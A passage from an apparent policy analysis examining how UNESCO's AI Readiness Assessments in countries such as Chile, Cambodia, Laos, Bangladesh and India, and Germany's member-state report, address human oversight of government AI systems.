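UNESCO (2024) produced Mexico's report with the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence and more than 250 participants. Slides from Secihti, the Mexican science ministry, cite the report's findings that Mexico has no national AI strategy but has notable legal strengths in protecting human rights, data and privacy. According to the slides, Mexico launched Latin America's first AI strategy in 2018. Unlike Chile, it did not keep its policy in place.

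Mexico's lack of an AI strategy also makes the assessment less informative about oversight. UNESCO asks whether a country's AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment. A Mexican ministry might still assess its systems carefully without a strategy, but UNESCO's question would not capture this.

In El Salvador, UNESCO and the National Artificial Intelligence Agency presented the country's report on 10 June 2026. El Salvador in English's *UNESCO Recognizes El Salvador as an AI Leader in Latin America* (2026) reports a "perfect score" for the legal and regulatory framework and first place in Latin America for the number of open-source repositories. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* counts data protection and cybersecurity laws among the country's strong legal structures.

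The perfect score is hard to interpret. UNESCO's 2023 questionnaire has no formula for a total legal score, so the figure probably comes from an outside index or a calculation added for El Salvador. Either way, it is little evidence of human oversight, which the standard questions do not cover. A data protection law may include a right to human review, as Chile's new one does. Cybersecurity laws protect a benefits system from intruders but do not help an honest claimant flagged by it.

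The headline also gives the result more authority than UNESCO normally claims for these reports. The reports on Chile and Mexico, and UNESCO's *Guatemala* (2026), carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily UNESCO's. A government has an obvious reason to publicize a high score rather than a list of missing laws, but presenting its report as recognition by UNESCO goes beyond what such a notice allows.

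The early reports may shape later ones. One of Guatemala's two consultants, José Antonio Guridi Bustos, appears to be the José Antonio Guridi who worked on Chile's report. TNO Vector reports that other countries have asked the institute, through UNESCO, how to carry out the assessment. If Chilean and Dutch researchers advise new teams to ask who can overrule an AI system, later reports could cover human oversight properly.

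## Country assessments in Asia and Africa

Cambodia's country report is more specific about human oversight than Chile's, although both teams started from the same questionnaire. The Cambodian team recommended guidelines that would keep ethical and legal responsibility with people or legal entities, and a health policy that would let patients refuse AI. But in 2025 Cambodia had no finished AI strategy, no general data protection law and too few skilled officials, so it was unclear who would carry out this advice. Bangladesh and Laos have similar problems. India has more laws and expertise to build on, but its government mostly prefers voluntary guidelines.

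Cambodia's assessment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Bangladesh unveiled its report on 20 November 2025, according to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025). Laos started its assessment in January 2025 and scheduled its report launch for 27 January 2026 (UNESCO, 2026). India's report came out at an AI summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. The Maldives, Viet Nam and Bahrain also have reports. Bahrain was the second Gulf state to complete the process, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness* (2025).

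### Human oversight in the Cambodian and Lao reports

The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology (CADT), a public training and research institute, prepared UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025) with an expert from UNESCO's network. The report mentions human oversight on four pages. The summary of findings in UNESCO's *LAO P.D.R. Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) does not mention human oversight.

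| Question | Cambodia | Laos (summary of findings, from p. 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name human oversight or determination? | Oversight: yes, on health (pp. 30, 59), in advice on guidelines (p. 52) and in a French example (p. 50). Determination: no | Neither |
| Which existing laws does it credit? | The constitution, Criminal Code, Civil Code and E-Commerce Law on privacy (pp. 18–19); the Telecommunications Law (p. 17); the Criminal Procedure Code on due process (p. 21) | The Cybercrime Law, Data Protection Law and Digital Government Decree, none with provisions specific to AI |
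| Does it mention life and death decisions? | No. It covers AI in health care, but not AI in policing or defence | No. It mentions digital health projects that do not focus on AI |
| What does it recommend on oversight? | Guidelines on oversight and responsibility (p. 52); human intervention and patient refusal in health care (p. 59); AI ethics officers in public bodies (p. 46) | Turning general references to AI into "clear legal mechanisms to protect citizens" |

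The advice on page 52 closely follows paragraph 35 of the Recommendation. It omits the word "existing" before "legal entities", but this makes no difference unless Cambodia gives AI legal personality. The team also wanted the guidelines to define how staff who work with AI delegate authority, but this advice covers only delegation between people. The guidelines would put paragraph 36 into practice if they also required ministries to record which decisions they had delegated to software and who had approved the delegation.

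On health, the team asked for a policy that defines the role of human oversight and gives patients clear ways to refuse AI or reach a person. This is weaker than paragraph 123(e), which reserves the final decision for humans. But it gives patients more choice than paragraph 127, which lets people refuse only AI that imitates a living being. A Cambodian patient could also refuse a program that reads X-rays, although this would be of little use in a hospital where nobody else can read them.

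The Cambodian report does not address life-and-death decisions. The team sent questions to 21 institutions, with six for the health ministry and seven for the interior ministry, but none for the defence ministry. The report describes how three ministries, including the interior ministry, monitor websites and social media and can shut them down (p. 22), but does not say whether they use AI to do so.

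### How Cambodia produced its answers

CADT researched preliminary answers and then divided the questions among the institutions. The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, which leads on AI policy, received 137 questions, more than twice as many as any other institution. The team gave officials a set of answers from Chile as a model. Officials who followed it had little reason to bring up human oversight, since the questionnaire didn't ask about it and Chile's report barely mentioned it.

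A first version was ready in less than two months. In February 2025, more than 120 people from government, universities, business and civil society reviewed it at a workshop. They asked for child protection laws, simpler purchasing rules, regular data protection audits and more training. UNESCO's account of the workshop lists no request for a human check on automated decisions.

Some of the text in Cambodia's report evidently came from elsewhere. A paragraph on page 56 praises Saudi Arabia's progress in AI research and advises "KSA" to work more closely with leading research centres. The Cambodian minister's foreword is almost identical to UNESCO's and thanks the minister's own government. The team rated public awareness campaigns a high priority on page 53 and a low priority on page 61. Chile's consultants similarly gave two ratings to purchasing rules.

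The sentences on human oversight may therefore be standard wording rather than a response to anything the team found in Cambodia. They are still good advice, but a ministry could not learn from them which AI systems need a human check.

### The welfare claimant in Cambodia

If the ministry with the fraud detection system were in Cambodia, the claimant would have had even less protection in 2025 than in Chile in 2023. As in Chile, the ministry would not have had to tell her that it used AI, and it could have bought the system without special approval. But in Chile she could have asked about the system under the law on access to government information, while Cambodia had only a draft of such a law.

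The draft law on personal data would not have helped either. It follows the EU's data protection law in many respects and gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data and to object to its use, but it applies only to private organisations. The team pointed out that the Recommendation calls for privacy protection in the public sector too.

If the claimant went to court, the judge would have no special procedure for finding out how the system worked and no liability rules written for harm caused by AI. The team named the Criminal Procedure Code as the main law protecting due process, but that code is for criminal cases and is of little use to someone whose benefits have stopped.

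The team recommended fixing most of this by the end of 2026. It wanted the data law to protect people from the government's use of their data, and the information law to cover AI in government. It also wanted new rules for purchasing AI. It recommended liability and redress for AI harms too, but listed them in the same item as changes to the Criminal Code. A rule on compensation would help the claimant more, since criminal law would help her only if someone had committed a crime.

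The proposed AI ethics officers could help her sooner, because a ministry can appoint one without waiting for a law. They would oversee impact assessments, audits and monitoring within public institutions. But the team did not propose letting them overrule decisions or suspend systems, so an officer who found that most flags were wrong could only report it.

### Who could oversee an imported system

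Cambodia will probably import many of its more powerful AI systems. One business database listed two AI companies based in the country, and another listed one AI start-up (p. 36). The team found no Cambodian AI patents (p. 33). The government's projects were modest, including a translation app and a tool that reads Khmer text aloud. The team warned that health care AI systems developed abroad could be biased (p. 31).

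Several people and institutions could oversee an imported system, but each had a serious weakness in 2025.

| Possible overseer | What it could check | Main obstacle in Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| The official or doctor who uses the system | Whether a result fits the person concerned | Few people with AI skills in the ministries (p. 16) |
| The ministry that buys it | The contract, the settings and the results of a local trial | No purchasing rules for AI (p. 21) |
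| A data protection regulator | How a company uses personal data | The law was a draft and excluded public bodies (p. 19) |
| A court | Whether a decision was lawful | No special way to obtain information about the system (p. 21) |

CADT has taught about 13,000 civil servants from 31 ministries and agencies, mostly in digital skills, data management and cybersecurity. Its module on the ethics of AI, designed with UNESCO, is part of a master's programme that few officials will attend. The doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors even after training on AI, so a general computing course is unlikely to prepare officials to challenge a fraud score.

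The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications leads on AI governance, is writing a strategy to promote AI in its own sectors, and develops AI tools itself. The draft data law provides for a regulator, but the team warned that this could change because data protection falls entirely within the ministry's powers. If the ministry took on the regulator's job, it would supervise the industry it promotes. The public oversight described in paragraph 35 would be more credible if it came from a body with no stake in the technology's success.

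These overseers probably won't see how a foreign company trained its model, but they can still examine what the system does locally. A hospital could run an imported program on 200 old X-rays with known diagnoses, count the mistakes, and repeat the test after each update. It would need good records, a few competent staff, and a working copy of the program, but no other cooperation from the developer. The results would also be closer to the evidence Green wants than a written description of how doctors can override the program.

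The contract is probably the best place to require the rest. A ministry could insist on a record of every decision, explanations in Khmer, a way to switch the system off, and a local representative whom a court can reach. Small countries have limited bargaining power with large suppliers, and Cambodia has no seat on the committees that write international AI standards (p. 40). Suppliers would find it harder to refuse if neighbouring governments asked for the same terms together.

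Another option is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new technology, which the team recommended for 2026–2027. Its examples included a French sandbox in which the data protection authority coached eight public service projects and helped them define "meaningful human oversight". Before a ministry in Cambodia signs a contract, a sandbox could test whether officials notice wrong results. But the team suggested starting with sectors such as finance, agriculture and tourism, where AI would make fewer life-and-death decisions than in hospitals.

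Contracts and sandboxes also don't cover AI that nobody formally buys. In a CADT survey of 476 lecturers at 20 universities, 74.5% had used generative AI to help them teach, although the country had no policy on AI in education (pp. 34–35). Officials can likewise use a chatbot without any decision by their ministry. Under paragraph 36, ceding control should be a human choice, but in such cases each employee makes that choice alone. A short rule on which decisions staff may not base on a chatbot would be an easy first step.

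Strict rules on human decisions can also do more harm in poorer countries. Matthias's program for diagnosing lung cancer was meant for places without an expert. Where no eye specialist works within a day's travel, people with diabetes may not be screened at all unless software does it. Paragraph 123(e) makes no allowance for this. Under the Cambodian team's vaguer request to "define the role of human oversight", the health ministry could approve such screening, provided that it also arranged for someone to examine the patients with positive results and a sample of the others.

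### Laos and Chinese health AI

Laos may face these choices sooner. UNESCO found that the country had no laws on AI transparency, accountability or redress, that foreign platforms dominated the market, and that budget shortfalls threatened its online government services. The concern about foreign platforms was mainly economic, because they could keep local developers from gaining experience. But local developers are also best able to examine imported systems, so a shortage of experienced ones weakens oversight.

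Researchers and officials discussed Laos's options at a meeting in Vientiane in October 2025, which Orlowski (2026) summarises in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable Report*. According to NUS's *ASEAN Regional AI Governance Roundtable (Vientiane, Lao PDR)*, the draft national AI strategy is open about limits in infrastructure, skills, data and coordination, and puts ethical safeguards and gradual training ahead of rapid deployment. The summary compares AI governance to a "seatbelt" that makes it safe to speed up. Google's charitable arm funded the event, which may have influenced the choice of comparison.

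Within about six weeks of the report's launch, Lao officials signed memoranda of understanding with Chinese companies on AI in health care, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Laos Advances AI Governance and National Health AI Initiatives* (2026). This fits poorly with a strategy of building safeguards first. But a memorandum usually comes before a detailed contract, so the health ministry may still have time to decide who makes the final diagnosis, who can stop the software, and where a harmed patient can complain.

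The assessment gives the ministry only indirect help with this. One of its key recommendations is to create a National AI Council or have existing coordination bodies cover AI, according to United Nations in Lao PDR's *Remarks at Capacity Building Programme on AI Governance*. A council could stop ministries from signing incompatible agreements and could adopt standard contract terms for all of them. Doctors would still have to check individual diagnoses, because a council could not.

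### The families a system misses in Bangladesh

Human review of each decision does not help people whom the system never brings to anyone's attention. MEA Tech Watch's *World Bank* (2026) describes a study in Bangladesh that used mobile phone data to identify households eligible for social protection. The method correctly identified only 32% of the eligible families, and just 45% of surveyed households thought it was fair.

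In the fraud example, a wrong flag produces a file that an official can reject, but in the Bangladeshi study the typical error was leaving out a family that qualified. If 1,000 families qualified, the method would find 320 and miss 680. An official who checked every family on the list could remove some that did not qualify, but would have no reason to look for the 680. Families without a phone, who may be among the poorest, might leave no data to analyse.

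To reach them, the government would have to let families apply in person or survey households the system passed over. The 32% shows that outsiders can measure a system's failures by comparing the families it selects with those who qualify, even if they cannot inspect the software. It does not prove that officials would do better without phone data, since older ways of choosing recipients also miss people.

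Bangladesh's draft national AI policy for 2026–2030 proposes an independent oversight committee, according to Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment*. The committee could check how many eligible families a system misses, but it needs an Act of Parliament that nobody had drafted. The policy also relies throughout on a new data governance authority that was not yet operating, and it sets no date for establishing it. In August 2026, MEA Tech Watch still described the policy as under development.

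Bangladesh's record gives good reason to doubt that these bodies will appear soon. The country drafted an AI strategy with detailed plans in 2019–2020 but carried out almost none of them. Policy Magazine attributes this partly to political upheaval, but more to the lack of binding commitments by institutions. Jahangir argues in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?* that the country is adding AI to a "flimsy foundation", so its gaps widen as the technology advances.

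The government issued ordinances on cyber protection, personal data and data governance in 2025. Capacity4dev, an EU website on development, reports that rights advocates worry about broad executive powers and too little accountability. According to Ungovr, the personal data ordinance dates from 6 November 2025, but its enforcement is delayed. Until enforcement begins, a rejected family may have legal rights that no authority enforces.

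The finished report came out two weeks after that ordinance and so cannot have caused it, though a draft had been available since April and might have had some influence. The assessment is more likely to have influenced the AI policy, which was still unfinished when the report came out. But an AI policy had already been drafted in 2024, and the new one had several authors with aims of their own. One of them, Nazam Laila, told SOAS, the London university where she was a doctoral researcher, that she had championed digital sovereignty and human-centred AI. The proposal for an oversight committee could have come from any of these sources.

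### What changed in Cambodia, Laos and India

The governments of Cambodia and Laos were already writing AI strategies when UNESCO's assessments took place. Cambodia's had reached a second draft by the time the assessment team finished its report. UN-ESCAP, the UN's economic commission for the region, had helped with the strategy, and the prime minister had instructed the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications to speed up its work on AI policy. The OECD lists the strategy for 2025–2030 as a draft with six priorities, including ethical and responsible AI. UNESCO's assessment may have strengthened that priority.

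Cambodia's planned AI ethics guideline could do more for human oversight than the strategy. During the assessment, the ministry was drafting the guideline to cover all AI systems and follow both the UNESCO Recommendation and a guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in February 2024. If the final guideline contains a duty of human oversight, UNESCO and ASEAN will deserve equal shares of the credit, UNESCO more for the Recommendation than for the assessment.

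At a workshop for the assessment in March 2025, the official in charge of Laos's AI strategy was already reporting progress, according to The Star's *AI set to advance digital governance, industry, ethics in Laos* (2025). KPL's *Lao PDR sets course for National AI Strategy* reports that a speaker at the launch ten months later called the assessment a "strategic compass" for home-grown AI. Work on the strategy and the assessment therefore overlapped, and each probably influenced the other. This gave UNESCO a better chance to affect the strategy than if it had reported after the strategy was adopted, but it makes the effect hard to measure.

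India set out its general approach in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which its electronics ministry, MeitY, published in November 2025, three months before UNESCO's assessment of the country came out. CSOH's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) calls the guidelines India's main framework for AI governance and describes the approach as hands-off, with a preference for self-regulation. UNESCO's assessment described a mix of general laws, standards for particular sectors and voluntary guidelines. According to TelecomLive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness*, the people consulted supported the government's reliance on principles but wanted a clearer review of gaps in regulation and better coordination between the central government and the states.

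Coordination with India's states matters for human oversight because they run the police and most public hospitals. A state police force could choose to ignore a central guideline on human decisions. According to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*, awareness of AI is also lower outside the biggest cities. The officials who most need guidance may therefore be the last to receive it.

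On 13 April 2026, two months after the launch, India set up an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy, the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) reports. The November guidelines had already proposed an AI Governance Group, so the idea was at least five months old, but UNESCO's report may have added some urgency, particularly on coordination.

UNDP, another UN agency, also offers such assessments. It had completed 26 by July 2026, with 10 more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). It also helped to launch Bangladesh's UNESCO report. When several agencies advise the same ministry, a new clause on human oversight rarely has a single origin, and governments have little reason to record which adviser suggested it.

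### Kazakhstan and Ghana

Both countries have only begun their assessments. Kazakhstan's will cover human rights, inclusion, gender equality and transparency, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*. Human oversight is not on that list, but the national team can add it.

According to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*, Ghana expects its assessment to inform a forthcoming national AI strategy and help identify gaps in oversight. The European Commission supports the assessment. The communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, spoke of AI's potential in health care and of the risks of bias, lost privacy and disruption to jobs. If Ghana's hospitals buy AI from abroad, the most useful questions the assessment team could ask the health ministry are who will test each system on Ghanaian patients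 and who will have the authority to switch it off.

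## What governments report to UNESCO

A Readiness Assessment takes place only where a government wants one, but every member state must report to UNESCO on what it has done about the Recommendation. The questionnaire for the first round of reports had 44 questions, none of them about human oversight. Germany's published answers do not mention human oversight, although some of the laws they list require it. It is unclear how many other states replied, or whether UNESCO has published a consolidated report on the answers.

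### States monitor themselves

Under paragraph 131 of the Recommendation, states should "credibly and transparently monitor and evaluate" their own policies on AI ethics, using quantitative and qualitative evidence. UNESCO "can contribute" through the Readiness Assessment, the Ethical Impact Assessment, a method for evaluating AI ethics policies before and after they take effect, better research and reporting on such policies, and the sharing of data and good practice.

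Paragraph 132 calls for broad participation in monitoring, including by vulnerable people. In the welfare case, the ministry could ask claimants whose payments it had stopped whether they ever reached someone who could help. Paragraph 133 calls for continuous monitoring in proportion to the risks and mentions tracer studies, which follow the same people over time. Following wrongly flagged claimants could show how many fell behind on their rent before an official corrected the mistake.

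None of these paragraphs calls on states to send the results to UNESCO or requires an outside evaluator. Paragraph 133 expressly includes self-evaluations.

The method for evaluating policies would be the most useful of the five for human oversight. It could be used to test whether officials correct more errors after a law requires them to check an AI system's output. However, UNESCO (2025) mentions its two assessment tools but no such method in its submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

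### Russia's objection

According to UNESCO's rapporteur, Russia argued at the last negotiating session in June 2021 that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, "which is not for UNESCO to do". It also thought the subject was too new for such a long section, and wanted both assessment tools to be available only "upon request". The chair refused to reopen the text because Russia's amendments were new, so Russia reserved its position.

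Many states disagreed, replying that UNESCO already sets standards, trains officials and develops methods. They also pointed out that they had added the words "interested Member States" to paragraph 49, so UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted its help. UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for social and human sciences said that practical tools were part of its mandate and that it had supported earlier standards in the same way.

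This reply defends UNESCO's right to offer tools. The rapporteur records no one claiming that UNESCO also has a right to judge how a government behaves. Russia lost the argument over the wording but still got most of what it wanted, because a government can decline both assessments and remains responsible for evaluating its own policies.

Russia's point about timing had some merit, because there was little evidence in 2021 on which AI policies worked, and a fixed standard for judging them would have involved a lot of guesswork. But the lack of evidence is a reason to start collecting it early, which requires more monitoring.

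### The duty to report

UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on the action they have taken on the agency's recommendations. Because the constitution is a treaty, this duty is legally stronger than anything in the Recommendation. Even a government that ignores the principle of human oversight must therefore report to UNESCO.

Descriptions of this duty vary in strength. In its working document of April 2020, UNESCO wrote that states would be "invited" to report, generally every four years. The reports would be used for monitoring and help to identify gaps, emerging risks and any new principles that AI might require. The Österreichische UNESCO-Kommission's *Stellungnahme des Fachbeirats Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), a statement by its advisory board on AI ethics, is firmer and closer to UNESCO's constitution. It states that all member states must now report every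 four years on their progress in regulating AI.

Under UNESCO's general rules, the first reports would have been due before the General Conference of 2023. Germany sent its first report in February 2025, so UNESCO seems to have followed the four-year cycle instead.

UNESCO's staff normally draft the questions for such reports, and the Executive Board approves them. The Board has 58 member states and meets between sessions of the General Conference. The Director-General then sends the questions to governments. For a separate recommendation on science and scientific researchers, UNESCO (2026) notes in a submission on Austria that this was done through a circular letter with guidelines, dated 28 November 2024. The staff summarise the replies, the Board discusses the summary, and the General Conference receives it with the Board's comments.

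Governments approve the questions they will have to answer. A question about how often officials overrule AI systems could embarrass many governments, so the Board has little incentive to insist on one.

The General Conference met in Samarkand in November 2025, nine months after Germany reported. A consolidated report to that session would be the most likely source for the number of replies and for anything governments had written about human oversight, but it is unclear whether the Conference received one. UNESCO's submission to the UN commission, written shortly before the session, does not mention the reporting round. Until figures on the replies are available, the share of governments that claim to have put the principle into practice is unknown.

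### What Germany counted as implementation

Germany's federal government agreed its answers with the 16 states and took contributions from experts. The first ten questions were about promoting the Recommendation and using UNESCO's tools. The other 34 closely followed the five dimensions of the Readiness Assessment, so they had the same gap on human oversight.

Four questions gave Germany an opening to describe human oversight anyway.

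| Question, in simpler words | Germany's answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do binding laws mention AI or algorithms? | Yes, including the EU's AI Act and Germany's Road Traffic Act | Both laws require human supervision of some systems |
| Must the government tell people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services? | Yes, under the AI Act | The duties it cited did not apply yet |
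| Does a law or policy provide for monitoring, redress and remedy? | Yes, the AI Act and general civil law | Who can correct a decision, and how quickly |
| Is there a liability regime for harm caused by AI? | Yes, general civil liability, with EU talks on an AI liability law continuing | How a ministry, a developer and an official would share the liability |

The first omission is the most surprising, because Germany had good examples to report. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Road Traffic Act allows driverless cars on public roads only if a person supervises them remotely and can switch off the driving system. This is a more concrete example of paragraph 36 than most countries could offer, because parliament has decided to cede control in a limited context and has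 given the person in a named role the power to take it back. Germany listed the Road Traffic Act only as a law that regulates AI without using the term.

The second answer, a "yes", can mislead. It implied that German benefit claimants had a right to be told about the use of AI, but in February 2025 most of the AI Act's duties, including this one, were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. The right is useful because it covers high-risk systems that "assist" in decisions as well as those that make them, so a ministry could not avoid it by having an official confirm each flag.

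Germany's answer on liability went out of date the same month, when the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI liability law. Because governments report every four years, the answer could stand uncorrected until 2029.

Much of the rest describes activities rather than rules. Germany listed a translation of the Recommendation, a comic strip, and many events on subjects such as gender, culture and cooperation with Africa. None of its national UNESCO commission's events had human oversight in the title. Germany also listed university ethics committees and a 2023 opinion by the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government. The council's main message was that AI must not replace human beings, which is directly relevant to the principle, but Germany cited the opinion without describing it.

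Germany named 14 federal bodies that had promoted the Recommendation or at least knew about it. They include the health and justice ministries, which deal with two of the Recommendation's most specific rules on human decisions, but not the defence ministry. The defence ministry may still have known about the text, but its absence suggests that nobody in the German government regarded the rule on life and death decisions as mainly a military matter.

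Germany reported that it had used neither of UNESCO's tools, the Readiness Assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment, and was not interested in doing so with UNESCO staff. In late 2021 it had instead commissioned an academic study of five of the Recommendation's policy areas. The study covered ethical governance, which includes the paragraph on courts, but not health. However, Germany's development ministry funded the assessment method that GIZ, the country's development agency, built on the Recommendation.

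The laws were the only measures Germany reported that could protect someone from a decision no person had checked. The most important ones came from the EU, and Germany did not claim that the Recommendation had caused them. It had no reason to, because UNESCO asked whether laws existed, not what had changed since 2021. One of the listed laws, on stock exchanges, has referred to computer algorithms since 2007. A report like this can show that a country has relevant rules, but it can rarely show that the Recommendation had an effect.

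The questionnaire produced some precise figures. For example, Germany used an industry estimate to calculate that it had 0.0000355 data centres per person. Germany did not report how many automated decisions its officials had reviewed or reversed, because UNESCO did not ask.

Germany's answers don't show what other governments reported. A country without the AI Act would have had fewer laws to list and might have relied more on guidelines or simply repeated UNESCO's principles. Any of these would have been an acceptable answer to the questionnaire.

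### UNESCO's totals across countries

UNESCO has published more about its assessments than about governments' reports. In the submission to the UN commission, it said the Readiness Assessment was "being implemented in over 70 countries", which is more than a third of its members and up from 58 in September 2024. It also mentioned 28 assessments in African countries.

Three funders account for most of this work.

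| Funder | Countries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 4, then 5 and 6 more | 15 |
| Japan | 6 in a pilot, then 12 and 6 more | 24 |
| European Commission | 18, for both of UNESCO's tools | 18 |

If no country appears twice, the total is 57. Outside money therefore seems to strongly influence which countries go through an assessment. Wealthy countries can pay for their own, as the Netherlands did, or go without one, as Germany did. As a result, UNESCO may learn least about some of the heaviest government users of AI.

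UNESCO did not say how many assessments countries had completed or published. "Being implemented" could mean that a country had just held a launch event or that it had finished its report, so the figure of 70 is a better measure of interest in the tool than of results. The McGovern Foundation was funding a synthesis of the completed assessments and a revision of the method. The same project includes a toolkit on AI and nature and a study on AI and gender, but UNESCO mentioned no equivalent on human oversight.

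The submission also names the obstacles that the assessments have found, with an example for each dimension:

- *Legal.* Unclear rules on sharing and managing data hold back AI policy. In Chile, ministries had trouble coordinating on data quality.
- *Social and cultural.* Data often leaves out rural people, women and speakers of local languages. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside.
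- *Scientific and educational.* Technical skills are scarce. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of about 44%.
- *Economic.* Research funding is low. Indonesia spends 0.2% of its GDP on research and development.
- *Technical.* Internet access is uneven. In Kenya, the figure was 17% in rural areas and 44% in cities.

Several of these obstacles would weaken human oversight, although none of them is about oversight itself. An official with no basic computer skills is unlikely to question a risk score, and a tool trained on city data will make more mistakes in villages, where there may be nobody to notice them. The UN commission had asked about AI in science and innovation, so UNESCO had no particular reason to discuss officials who approve fraud flags or doctors who defer to software.

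Human oversight appears once in the submission, as a topic that companies discuss in UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI. The council is a network for exchanging experience, and UNESCO did not report what its members do differently as a result.

### Unchecked answers and missing reports

Self-reporting is cheap, stays within the limits that states insisted on in 2021, and makes ministries talk to each other, since someone has to collect the answers. If the government publishes the answers, a journalist or an opposition politician can compare them with what ministries do. Germany's answer on informing the public would be easy to challenge in this way.

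UNESCO's reporting procedure includes no inspection. A government that reported a national algorithm register would look transparent even if the register left out most systems, as national auditors found the Dutch register did. Unlike national auditors, UNESCO has no power to count a country's systems or test whether the people supervising them notice errors.

Some governments don't report. Austria sent no report on the science recommendation for 2017 to 2021, and by early 2026 it had not sent one for the following period either. In a contribution to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records, UNESCO invited Austria to submit a report, which made the gap public. Austria had also missed one round of reporting on discrimination in education but took part in the next, so a missing report may reflect a shortage of staff more than a refusal.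 These records don't show whether Austria has reported on AI.

Missing reports would also distort any overall percentage UNESCO published. Suppose 90 of its 194 members replied and 60 of them said they had a law on human oversight. UNESCO could truthfully announce that two thirds of reporting states had such a law, but those 60 would be only 31% of its members. The true share would probably be closer to the lower figure, because governments with little to report have less reason to reply.

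UNESCO (2024) evaluated periodic reporting on its culture conventions and on three culture recommendations. A similar study of the first round of AI reporting could compare a sample of governments' answers with the laws they cite, which would take a few lawyers rather than a team of inspectors.

Evidence from outside government would help even more. Paragraph 139 calls civil society "an important actor", but the Recommendation provides no way for a campaign group to respond to its government's report. The Universal Periodic Review accepts submissions from such groups. In Austria's previous review, one concern was possible discrimination by algorithms in employment services. This probably referred to a system the public employment service had developed to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service said its advisers would make the final decision. If Austria had described that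 system to UNESCO, it could have cited the advisers as proof of human determination, and nobody else could have used the procedure to report how often the advisers disagreed with its predictions.
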